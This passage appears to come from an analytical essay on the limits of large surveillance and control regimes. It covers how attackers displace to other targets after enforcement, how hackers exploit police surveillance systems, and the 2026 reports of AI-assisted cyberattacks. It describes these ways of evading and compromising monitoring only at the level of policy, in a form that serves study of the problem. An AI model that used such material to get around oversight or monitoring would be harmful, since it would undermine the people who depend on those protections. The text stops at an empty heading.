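If a group adapts in 6 months and the authorities take 12 to respond, the group is ahead two-thirds of the time. If its activity falls to 40% of normal while it is exposed and recovers only to 80% afterwards, its average activity is (6 × 0.4 + 12 × 0.8) ÷ 18, or 67% of normal. The authorities would then prevent a third of the violence even though they adapt more slowly. If the group recovered fully, they would prevent only a fifth.

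That calculation suits a government that wants fewer bombings, but it is much less useful to a control regime that must prevent even one catastrophic attack, because an attacker needs only one of those 12-month gaps, if it lasts long enough to prepare.

Researchers have rough evidence about g. Al-Qaeda took about two years to restrict its meetings after the drone campaign intensified, and the fading effect of Iraq's phone masts hints at a much faster response. Researchers know much less about b, the lasting burden of a countermeasure that works. To measure it, they would need records of when authorities introduced many different defences, when groups changed their behaviour, and how many attacks followed over several years, including in neighbouring areas. The sample would have to include groups that the authorities destroyed early, which RAND's study of survivors left out. Governments hold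 most of these records. They could also introduce new surveillance tools in some districts before others, as Iraq's phone companies did by accident with their masts, and publish the results once the tools were out of date.

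## Does enforcement reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

The Ring of Steel protected London's financial district, but the Provisional IRA continued its attacks elsewhere in the city. A defence can also protect places it doesn't cover, because attackers who don't know how far it reaches may stay away from them. This is one way a diffusion of benefits occurs.

### When protecting one target makes things worse

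Suppose terrorists attack airliners 100 times a year and each attack does 10 units of harm, for a total of 1,000. New airport screening cuts these attacks to 20. Of the people behind the other 80, some give up and the rest switch to other attacks, such as bombing trains. Total harm then depends on how many switch and how much harm each new attack does.

| Attacks that move | Harm per moved attack | Harm from remaining airliner attacks | Harm from moved attacks | Total harm |
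|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 60 | 5 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 60 | 15 | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Let d be the share of the 80 attacks that move, and r the harm done by a moved attack divided by the harm done by an original one. Screening reduces total harm if:

d × r < 1

If half the blocked attacks move elsewhere, each has to do at least twice as much harm as before to cancel the benefit. Even if all of them move, the public gains as long as the new attacks do less damage. In the last row, three-quarters of the blocked attackers give up, but total harm still rises by a fifth because the rest switch to attacks that are five times as destructive. The number of attacks falls from 100 to 40, so a government that counted only attacks would think its policy had succeeded.

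### Metal detectors at airports

American airports began screening all passengers in 1973. In 1978, the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings after metal detectors were in place, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler studied what terrorists did instead.

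One study used quarterly counts of each type of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Its model predicted the count for each type from the recent counts for all types, which could show whether kidnappings, for example, tended to rise when hijackings fell. For each new policy, the study then estimated how far the count for each type departed from its earlier pattern once the policy began.

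After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, and so did incidents involving diplomats. But kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages in a building increased. Enders and Sandler concluded that terrorists treat some kinds of attack as substitutes, so a policy against one kind can increase another.

The substitute attacks may well have been worse. Many hijackers of the period released their passengers unharmed, whereas an assassination always kills someone. In an account published by the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypass protected buildings and attack people instead, there may be fewer incidents but greater harm to people. That would make r larger than 1. The metal detectors may still have done more good than harm, because d might have been small.

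The effect of the new screening is also hard to isolate because other things changed at about the same time. In February 1973, within weeks of its introduction, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which made a favourite destination less attractive. Militant groups in Europe and Latin America were also turning to kidnapping and assassination during the 1970s, for reasons that had little to do with American airports. Figures for terrorism alone also leave out the many hijackers who just wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. These hijackers were unlikely to take up assassination when they could no longer carry a gun onto an aircraft, so counting them would show a greater benefit from metal detectors.

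### Ordinary crime mostly stays put

Criminologists have tested for displacement much more often than terrorism researchers have. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier to commit, for example through better locks or street lighting. The evaluations included 574 checks for side effects, since one project might move crime to another street, time of day or kind of target. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the project's target, appeared in 27%. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the project's reduction.

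The 26% is a share of checks, not the share of prevented crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. Evaluators also tend to look for displaced crime nearby, so they could miss a burglar who moved across the city. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* partly answers this worry. It reviews 43 studies of projects that covered larger areas, where displacement was not common either.

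This is good evidence against the belief that crime always moves, but it may not apply to armed groups. Many ordinary crimes depend on an easy opportunity. Someone who would steal an unlocked bicycle from outside a shop may walk home if it is locked. An armed group that can't hijack an aircraft still has its members, its money and a political aim that other kinds of attack could serve. Enders compares such groups to businesses, which buy less of something when its price rises and more of whatever can replace it.

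Terrorists may move much farther than burglars do in response to enforcement. When rich countries protect their own territory, terrorists can attack those countries' citizens in places that can't afford the same protection. Evaluators who looked only at the rich country would miss these attacks and conclude that the protection had worked.

Displacement probably also depends on the type of measure a government uses. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks require more resources or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, which aim to capture or kill terrorists. A group can respond to metal detectors by using its resources elsewhere, but arresting its only bomb-maker makes every kind of bombing harder. During the drone campaign in Pakistan, which was an offensive measure, violence fell across the area the campaign covered.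 In Iraq, new phone masts didn't push attacks into neighbouring areas.

### Websites that sell attacks

Researchers can measure displacement online week by week. A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and police believe most customers are minors. Some want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

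*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) uses decoy computers that recorded attacks around the world, and compares the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 with the number expected from the season and the long-term trend. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method and four datasets to study two later waves of seizures. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each fall in attacks by its length in weeks, so 1.0 means that the operation prevented a week's worth of attacks.

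| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
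| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | At most 2.4 |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

All these effects were temporary. The largest total effect followed a phone call between an FBI agent and the owner of HackForums, who then shut the section where booters advertised. Police would need about five operations a year like the one in December 2018 to keep attacks a third below normal, and judging by the last row, repeated operations may not all work as well.

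Some of the estimates may also be too high. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), an independent study of the December 2018 seizures, found a smaller fall, although Collier and colleagues suspect this is because it did not adjust for seasonal variation. Three days after being seized, one booter had a new address among the million most popular websites. Vu and colleagues point out that attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so the December 2022 seizures may have achieved less than the table suggests.

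The Webstresser case shows how enforcement can redirect harm towards the enforcer. While attacks fell worldwide, those on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks. Dutch police had led the operation, and Collier and colleagues presume that the extra attacks were reprisals.

The seizures of December 2022 took down 48 booters, about half of all those working. Of these, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but the new sites had 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. The total number of attacks still recovered within about six weeks, probably because people found other booters or other ways to attack. The fall in visits therefore overstates the operation's lasting effect on attacks.

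In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, or that it takes more waves of takedowns to drive out the rest. In *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), they argue that it would still be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for more committed criminals. That is a sensible goal for a nuisance crime in which casual users do much of the damage, but it would be a poor one for a regime that aims to stop the few people who want to cause a catastrophe.

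A cheaper measure, advertising, reduced demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. Many customers had thought booters were legal, so some probably gave up when they learned otherwise, rather than switching to another booter. The effect faded soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

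### Online drug markets

The dark web is a part of the internet that hides the location of websites and their visitors. Drug dealers sell there through markets that resemble eBay, with product listings and customer reviews. In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several of these markets in Operation Onymous. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) uses the number of reviews to estimate sales on three large markets that the police closed and two that they left alone.

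Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that stayed open, so some of the operation's benefit spread beyond the markets that closed. Sales then recovered and were soon about twice as high as before. The markets had been growing quickly until the operation, so much of that increase might have happened anyway. Prices didn't rise, which suggests that the remaining dealers did not see much more risk in selling.

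Only 6% of the dealers who had sold solely on the closed markets appeared on the two surviving markets within four weeks, and 8% within 12 weeks. Some of the rest may have retired, but others may have changed their names, moved to smaller markets or gone back to selling in person. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* estimates that the operation, by police from 17 countries, reduced the number of sellers by 627. The number fell more, by 910, when Evolution, then the largest market, closed in 2015 after its administrators stole their customers' money.

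*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) traced Bitcoin payments around 24 market closures, some by police and others by administrators. Total trade recovered within nine days on average, compared with nine weeks after Onymous. The first figure is based on payments and the second on reviews, so they are not directly comparable. Onymous also closed several markets at once and frightened people away from others, while most of the 24 closures left plenty of familiar alternatives. About two-thirds of the users who moved went to the same new market, usually the one with the most trade.

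The median user who moved had traded $3,883, about ten times the $387 traded by the median user who did not. If enforcement mainly removes users who trade little, the number of users can fall sharply while sales hardly change.

### Moving people to where the police are waiting

In 2017 American and Dutch police planned for displacement in a joint effort that became known as Operation Bayonet. The FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest drug market, in early July without announcing it. Many of its users moved to Hansa, another market, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) reports that the police ran Hansa for 27 days, watched about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. They then closed Hansa and announced what they had done.

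*Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examined the 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the next refuge, that July and August. Half had come from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both. The other 40% had no recognizable history. Some may have been new, but their number rose just after the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, while the number of known Hansa sellers stopped growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think that many were old sellers who had abandoned their identities. If so, they lost more than the few days' trade a seller loses in an ordinary closure, because they also gave up good reviews, which can take years to build.

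Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces*, found that the number of sellers active on more than one market at once fell by 97% after Bayonet and stayed low until their data ended in early 2021. These sellers typically earned the most. Some may have become better at hiding the links between their accounts, which would make the fall look bigger than it was. The number of buyers soon recovered, and the trade as a whole kept growing. Police shut another such market, Archetyp, in June 2025. It had more than half a million users, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*.

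European police had even more success with encrypted phones. EncroChat sold phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for a six-month subscription, and had around 60,000 users, many of them in organized crime. French and Dutch investigators broke into the service in 2020 and read users' messages. By June 2023 this had led to 6,558 arrests, including 197 of what police call high-value targets, and authorities had seized or frozen close to €900 million, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023).

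When EncroChat closed, most of its users bought phones from a rival, Sky ECC, according to SC Media's *Arrests, sequestered funds in the wake of EncroChat disruption detailed*, which gives no count. Police broke into Sky ECC as well. The Independent reports that in March 2021 Belgian police arrested dozens of people and seized more than 17 tonnes of cocaine.

The FBI and its partners created a third service, ANOM, marketed it to criminals and ran it for nearly three years. It was already on sale when the other two closed, so criminals looking for a safer phone could unknowingly buy one from the FBI. Police intercepted 27 million messages, according to Hackread's *Seizure of EncroChat Enables Police Access to 115 Million Conversations*, and Arab News puts the results at more than 800 arrests and 32 tonnes of drugs. Criminals kept using special encrypted services after the FBI revealed the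 operation in June 2021, and police later took down another, Exclu.

Displacement helped the police in these cases because they controlled or could read the place people moved to. The model needs one more term to show this. If police stop a share v of the activity that moves, closing the old service reduces harm when:

d × r × (1 − v) < 1

Suppose closing a service moves 90% of the drug deals it disrupts to a new service, where they are as harmful as before. If police can't see the new service, harm from the disrupted deals falls by only 10%. If they can read it and stop 40% of the deals that moved, harm falls by 46%.

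But police who act on everything they read will soon give themselves away. The police running Hansa saw roughly 27,000 transactions and could not have stopped them all without raising suspicion. Letting drug deals go ahead may be acceptable, because one more delivery does limited harm and the evidence may convict a major dealer. However, a control regime that discovered a plot to release a deadly virus could not let the attack happen to protect a source.

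Infiltration also becomes harder to repeat, because each time police reveal that they were inside a service, criminals have more reason to distrust the next one. This distrust can slow criminals down, but it may also push the most careful into smaller groups that police find harder to enter. Arrests and seizures also don't measure how much total harm fell. Other dealers can replace those in prison, and cocaine remained widely available in Europe after all three operations.

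### What would show the net effect for terrorism

Governments have spent far more on counterterrorism than on fighting booters, yet they know less about its net effects. In its summary of a systematic review, Public Safety Canada reports "almost a complete absence of high quality scientific evaluation evidence" on counterterrorism. The few good studies gave mixed results. Some measures had no visible effect, and others may have increased terrorism.

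One reason is that terrorist attacks are rare. In one of Vu and colleagues' data sets, decoy computers recorded about 45,000 denial-of-service attacks a week before the December 2022 seizures, so the fall to about 25,000 stood out quickly. Suppose a new defence cuts a country's terrorist attacks from ten a year to eight. Chance alone can easily change the yearly total by three or more, so researchers would need about 17 years of data from before the defence and 17 from after it to have even odds of telling its effect from luck. Deaths are even harder to analyse, because a single attack can kill more people than all the others in a decade.

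Researchers could partly overcome this by combining data from many countries that introduced the same defence at different times. They would need to follow each group across every kind of attack and every country where it operates. Otherwise, they could mistake a bombing that moved abroad for one that was prevented. To estimate r, they would also need a common measure of harm, such as deaths and serious injuries.

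Public records of attacks reveal little about how much enforcement displaces attacks rather than preventing them, because they leave out plans that a group dropped. Captured documents, interrogations and trial evidence sometimes show which target a group considered first, why it abandoned that target and what it chose instead. A database of such decisions, including those that ended with no attack, would measure displacement much more directly than attack counts do.

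## Can hackers turn surveillance systems against their owners?

While Dutch police secretly ran the dark-web market Hansa, its users gave them thousands of postal addresses. Police and intelligence agencies can also reveal secrets through systems they trust. A hacker inside a surveillance system may learn whom the authorities suspect, who informs for them and how much they know. The groups in RAND's study seldom attacked such systems but gained a lot when they did, and that was before police kept most of their records on networks that a hacker can reach from another continent.

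### Why surveillance creates targets

Surveillance used to cost the police money each time. Governments have since replaced many of these repeated costs with large upfront investments, as Anderson explains in *Surveillance or Privacy?* British police investigating three similar rapes might once have paid phone companies thousands of pounds to find out whether any phone had been near all three crimes. The government then spent hundreds of millions of pounds and passed several laws. Detectives now only have to query a database, but a thief who gets in can search it just as easily.

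Keeping data in one place doesn't necessarily increase the average amount stolen. Suppose hackers have a 2% chance each year of breaking into any given database and copying everything in it. Whether a country keeps its records on 100 million people in one database or divides them equally among 100, it would lose an average of two million records a year. With 100 databases, it would lose roughly that many in a typical year and would almost certainly never lose everything at once. With one database, it would lose nothing in most years, but would have about a one-in-three chance of losing all 100 million records at least once in 20 years. A government can guard one database better than 100, but a larger database also attracts better attackers.

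The FBI's National Crime Information Center is a valuable target of this kind. Local, state and federal police use it to look up warrants, fugitives and missing people. Hackers broke into it in November 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). The breach could affect anyone who has ever been arrested or reported missing (Sabin, 2026, *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, declined to give details, citing the ongoing investigation (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*).

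In August of the same year, a ransomware attack also hit a system in which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives kept information about the targets of its investigations. In September a hacking group broke into the FBI's job site and allegedly stole data on every FBI employee. Anyone who held all these files would know a lot about both the police and the people they were looking for, though nobody has shown that one group has them all.

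Many people also need access to a surveillance system to keep it running. Officers search it, engineers repair it and suppliers update it, and any of them may be careless or dishonest. Edward Snowden, for example, had access as a contractor. According to *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists and political leaders, seemingly for money.

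### Should the law require a way in?

In many countries, the law requires phone companies to give the authorities access to communications, which is known as lawful interception. The United States made this compulsory in 1994. By 2015, American and British leaders wanted similar access to encrypted messages and locked phones. *Keys Under Doormats*, by Abelson and 14 other computer scientists and security experts, argued against this. The group did not object to lawful surveillance orders, but thought that building in access for the police would make everyone less secure.

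Guaranteed police access would undo some recent improvements in encryption. Many services now create a new key for each exchange and delete it afterwards, a practice called forward secrecy. An intruder can read new messages until somebody discovers him, but older messages stay safe. Police access would require someone to keep a lasting key, and whoever stole that key could read everything it had ever protected. With some common kinds of encryption, the thief could also forge messages that seemed to come from the original sender, so a court would have less reason to trust such messages as evidence.

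Police access would also make software more complicated and therefore more likely to contain mistakes. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build it in, and outsiders would find it hard to test a feature that police normally used in secret. Phone companies had far fewer systems to secure, yet when the US National Security Agency examined telephone switches built for mandatory wiretapping, it found security problems in every one submitted.

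The keys would be extremely valuable to thieves. Engineers normally protect them by storing them offline or dividing them among several holders, but the police wanted access too quickly for that. The independent parties in Bostrom's structured transparency would face the same problem, since an officer of the High-tech Panopticon might have only minutes to stop an attack. The parties would probably have to automate their approval, which would leave a thief with fewer people to get past.

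The risk of a break-in also grows with the number of users. Suppose 1,000 police agencies had access to a system, and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance per year of letting an intruder use its account. The chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 63%.

Abelson and colleagues thought that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If American police can demand a key, so can Chinese police, and few governments want their officials using products that a rival can open.

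Law-enforcement officials considered the danger manageable. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door" governed by clear laws and court orders. Because he accepted that hackers would exploit any weakness they found, he wanted access designed in from the start rather than improvised when the police arrived with a warrant. David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, said the country should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a warrant signed by the home secretary.

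William Barr, then US attorney general, made a more careful argument in 2019. He said that no product is perfectly secure, so society should weigh a small loss of security against the crimes that law enforcement access would help solve. He compared protection against 99% of threats with protection against 99.5%, and doubted that the difference justified the harm to public safety. But going from 99.5% to 99% doubles the number of threats that get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many serious crimes access would solve, and neither side has published a convincing estimate.

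In 2018, two British intelligence officials suggested that messaging companies could secretly add the police to a suspect's conversation, which would avoid the need for a master key. Technology companies and security experts objected that users could no longer trust an app to tell them who was in a conversation. The dispute has continued, and in early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers.

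In 1992 the FBI warned that within three years it would understand at most 40% of the conversations it tapped, and possibly none. This did not happen, and Abelson and colleagues argue that police surveillance became much more powerful. But their own case also had a weakness, since they could point to only a few known abuses of lawful interception. The best documented began in Greece in 2004, when unknown people used the interception features of a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months. The true number is probably higher, since the victims of a competent wiretap may never find out.

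### What China found in American phone networks

A much larger case came to light in 2024, when American investigators found that a Chinese state hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the biggest phone companies in the United States. The hackers collected a huge number of call records and listened to some politicians' calls. They also reached systems the companies used for court-ordered surveillance and copied some of the information covered by those orders.

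The list of people under surveillance may be the most useful thing in such a system to a foreign intelligence service. The service can warn any of its spies who are on the list, and it has some reason to think the others are safe. Abelson and colleagues mention that Chinese hackers had previously broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for this reason. American officials have not said publicly whether China used what Salt Typhoon found in the same way.

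The breach confirms part of the argument against mandated access. Interception systems attracted a capable enemy, and they held information that would have been harder to find elsewhere. But the hackers had broken into the phone networks more generally, and most of what they are known to have taken did not depend on the interception systems, including call records, which would have existed without any wiretap law.

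Court-ordered wiretapping continued as before, but the government's advice changed. In December 2024 American officials urged people to use encrypted calls and messages, almost a decade after Comey had campaigned for access to them. The FBI still wanted encryption to be "responsibly managed", by which it meant companies should be able to hand over messages under a court order. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 wiretap law also required phone companies to secure their networks against intruders. It reversed the ruling ten months later, under new leadership.

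### Hacktivists and the surveillance industry

A spy wants a penetrated system to keep running, because it keeps supplying information. Hacktivists usually want everyone to hear about it.

In 2014 a hacktivist using the name Phineas Fisher broke into Gamma, an Anglo-German company that sold spyware to governments, and published its internal files. The files helped campaigners understand the company and supported earlier evidence that Bahrain had used the spyware against activists and lawyers. The leak did not close the business, which carried on for years. Its German successor, FinFisher, became insolvent in 2022 during a criminal investigation into illegal exports. The investigation had started with a complaint about spyware found in Turkey.

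A year later, Phineas Fisher did far more damage to Hacking Team, an Italian competitor, by publishing about 400 gigabytes of its emails, contracts and program code. The files showed that the company had sold to Sudan, which it had denied, and to several other governments with poor human-rights records. This attack did stop a surveillance system from working, at least for a time, because Hacking Team asked its customers to stop using its main product now that anyone could study the code and learn to detect the product.

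The leak also exposed weaknesses in widely used software that Hacking Team had collected and kept secret. Criminals began using some of them within days, before most people had installed the fixes. This complicates the common proposal that police hack individual suspects' devices instead of relying on mandated access, because police who hack devices often depend on companies like Hacking Team, whose tools can also leak.

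Italy withdrew the company's general export licence in 2016, so it needed separate permission for sales outside Europe. A new owner merged it into Memento Labs in 2019. In 2025 security researchers found Memento's new spyware on computers in Russia and Belarus. Phineas Fisher, whom the police have never publicly identified, had badly damaged the firm, but its successor was back in the spyware business within a few years.

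In March 2021 another group of hacktivists gained access to cameras made by Verkada, an American company whose customers can watch their video over the internet. The group said it wanted to show how widespread video surveillance was and how easily outsiders could break into it. A single privileged account let the hackers see live video from up to 150,000 cameras in places such as hospitals, schools, prisons and a Tesla warehouse. These customers had bought their cameras separately but all depended on Verkada.

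The hackers lost their access after a journalist contacted Verkada, but the cameras kept recording throughout. In 2024 the company accepted a US government order to run a proper security programme, and in 2025 investors valued it at $4.5 billion, considerably more than before the breach. The publicity embarrassed Verkada, but few customers gave up cameras because of it.

### The police files of Belarus

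The Cyber Partisans had a more ambitious goal. The group formed in 2020, after Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, claimed victory in a disputed election and his police beat and arrested thousands of protesters. Most of its members were computer specialists, many of them living abroad.

In 2021 the group copied a large part of the Interior Ministry's data, including the national passport database, files on police officers and informers, and recordings of phone calls the ministry had tapped. It published some of this material and shared more with journalists. The data let opponents of the riot police identify many officers who had hidden their faces behind masks. The published recordings included calls by officials, whose phones the ministry had also tapped.

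In January 2022 the group also disrupted the state railway, which was carrying Russian troops and equipment towards the Ukrainian border, by attacking its computers. Ticket sales broke down, but outsiders could not establish how much the attack delayed the troops, and the railway restored its systems.

Despite the hacks, Lukashenko stayed in power and his government's surveillance continued. Police kept arresting opponents, sometimes just for subscribing to a banned channel on a messaging app. The hackers abroad were mostly out of reach, so people still in Belarus bore more of the risk. The lasting effect was to weaken the secrecy that protected police and informers. Anyone who joins the riot police now has to consider that his name may become public, and informers have to wonder whether the ministry can protect them.

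Hackers who steal a surveillance system's data also obtain information about the people under surveillance. A passport database holds records on millions of people who have harmed no one. The Cyber Partisans said they would not publish ordinary citizens' data, but those citizens now had to trust a secret group with it as well as the ministry.

### How a cartel followed the FBI

The deadliest example comes from organized crime. In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, head of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, someone connected to the cartel told an agent that it had hired a hacker. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), the hacker picked out an FBI official at the US embassy in Mexico City and obtained his call records and phone location. The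 hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people he met. The agent on the case said the cartel used this information to intimidate potential sources and witnesses and, in some instances, to kill them.

The cartel used the cameras without disabling anything, and for their intended purpose, to find out where somebody went and whom he met. In *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel*, Schneier concludes that the builders of a surveillance system can't control who will use it. The FBI couldn't fix the cameras because it didn't run them.

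A New York jury still convicted Guzmán in February 2019, and he went to prison for life. But it's hard to know how many other witnesses refused to talk after the killings. RAND's interviewees ranked human intelligence above any technology, and this attack targeted human sources.

The FBI was slow to adapt. In December 2022 the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General told the bureau that its response to this kind of threat was "disjointed and inconsistent". The FBI then classed the threat as a top-level risk and, in January 2023, set up a bureau-wide team to find the FBI's weaknesses. When auditors asked for the team's analysis, they received one page of very general points, although another FBI division had already identified many specific vulnerabilities. The FBI later said the page was only an outline. It had made smaller efforts before 2023, but it set up the bureau-wide team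 more than four years after the cartel's operation.

The auditors also found that commercial technology had made such operations easier for criminal groups and less sophisticated states. Some officials at the FBI and CIA called the threat "existential".

### Why exposure is easier than lasting damage

The attack on Hacking Team is the only publicly known one that disabled a surveillance product for more than a short time, and successors eventually replaced that product. All the other known attacks exposed information, but the cameras, wiretaps or police databases kept running or soon recovered.

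The difference arises because an attacker who copies and exposes secret files needs to succeed only once, while disabling a system, like smashing street cameras, works only until its owner repairs it. Governments and large companies usually have backups, spare equipment and money. A small supplier has less of all three, and Hacking Team also needed secrecy for its product to work.

These cases may exaggerate the pattern. Hacktivists choose attacks that will produce headlines, and leaked files are easy to publicize. A government that lost its cameras for a day might keep quiet about it. Intruders could also alter records, for instance by removing a suspect's name from a watch list. None of the cases here is known to have involved such tampering. It would be harder to notice than a leak or a breakdown, and it could do more harm to a control regime because officials would go on trusting the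 records.

Attackers may not need to do lasting damage. Hamas needed the cameras and guns along Gaza's border to fail for only one morning. A few hours without surveillance could also be enough for someone to release a deadly virus, if he had prepared in advance and knew when the outage would come. He would still have to hide those preparations while the system was working.

Exposure also hurts a regime. People may stop informing for a government that can't protect their names, and leaked recordings can show that officials have abused their power. The public sometimes benefits, as when voters and courts learned from the Hacking Team files about sales the company had concealed. But the regime would still lose tips from people who fear criminals and support from people who dislike the abuses.

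One partial solution is to keep less data, since nobody can steal a recording that its owner has already deleted. Forward secrecy is based on the same idea. A surveillance system could check its video immediately and keep only the few clips that seemed suspicious. But investigators who discovered a plot could not then go back and see whom the plotters had met the month before.

### AI-assisted hacking in 2026

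The hacktivists and the cartel's hacker worked before AI could do much of the job for them. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software designed to test an organization's own defences, together with cheap open AI models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. These AI agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than unaided human attackers, learned instantly from failure and cost little to run on a large scale.

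But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no abilities he couldn't have got elsewhere. It added that nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency rather than change their goals.

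This is encouraging for an organization that maintains its systems well, because an agent can't exploit a properly closed weakness even if it tries a million times. But large organizations seldom close all their weaknesses. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can now find in minutes. A worldwide surveillance system would have billions of sensors and a huge number of staff and suppliers, so it would probably always have some weakness of this kind. The agency's "nearly everything" also covers only the attacks it saw, and it may have missed skilled intruders who left no trace.

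A week later the NCSC sounded more worried, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risks for every organization. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet.

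The two statements are compatible, because the November one described what attackers were doing and the December one described what the best models could do in a test. Attackers may not yet have needed such abilities, since old weaknesses still let them in. If well-run organizations fix those weaknesses, more attackers will have a reason to look for new ones.

Hackers' targets include surveillance and police systems. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been attacking several kinds of critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, "including government and law enforcement". The FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks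 involving automated AI tools, including some on federal agencies and on state and local governments. Neither agency's warning shows that AI played a part in the November breach of the FBI's crime database.

Defenders have gained as well. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix weaknesses faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of Linux, software that runs many of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand weaknesses in its core the previous month. But a repair protects only those who install it. A phone may update itself overnight, while a city with thousands of old cameras may take months to install the repair, or never do it. In the meantime, attackers can study the repair to find the weakness it fixed.

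Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. The FBI nevertheless wants organizations to contain AI attacks automatically, while leaving final decisions about payments to people, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Automatic containment makes sense when an intruder works faster than any human can respond. In a surveillance system, though, it means disconnecting the affected sensors or databases, so protecting the data would mean losing some surveillance capacity during an attack.

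## Does surveillance create more opponents?

By beating and arresting protesters, Lukashenko's government helped create the Cyber Partisans, who later stole its files. A worldwide control regime might make enemies in the same way on a much larger scale. People who object to a regime can respond in three ways:

- They can evade it, for example by using banned software or hiding a number plate.
- They can resist it by protesting, voting, suing or breaking equipment.
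- They can turn to violence that endangers people.

An increase in censorship evasion, private hostility, protest or terrorism doesn't imply an increase in the others. Someone who bypasses a website block to look at a friend's photos isn't moving toward terrorism. A government can also face fewer protests while more of its citizens secretly hate it.

### The Ye Wenjie effect

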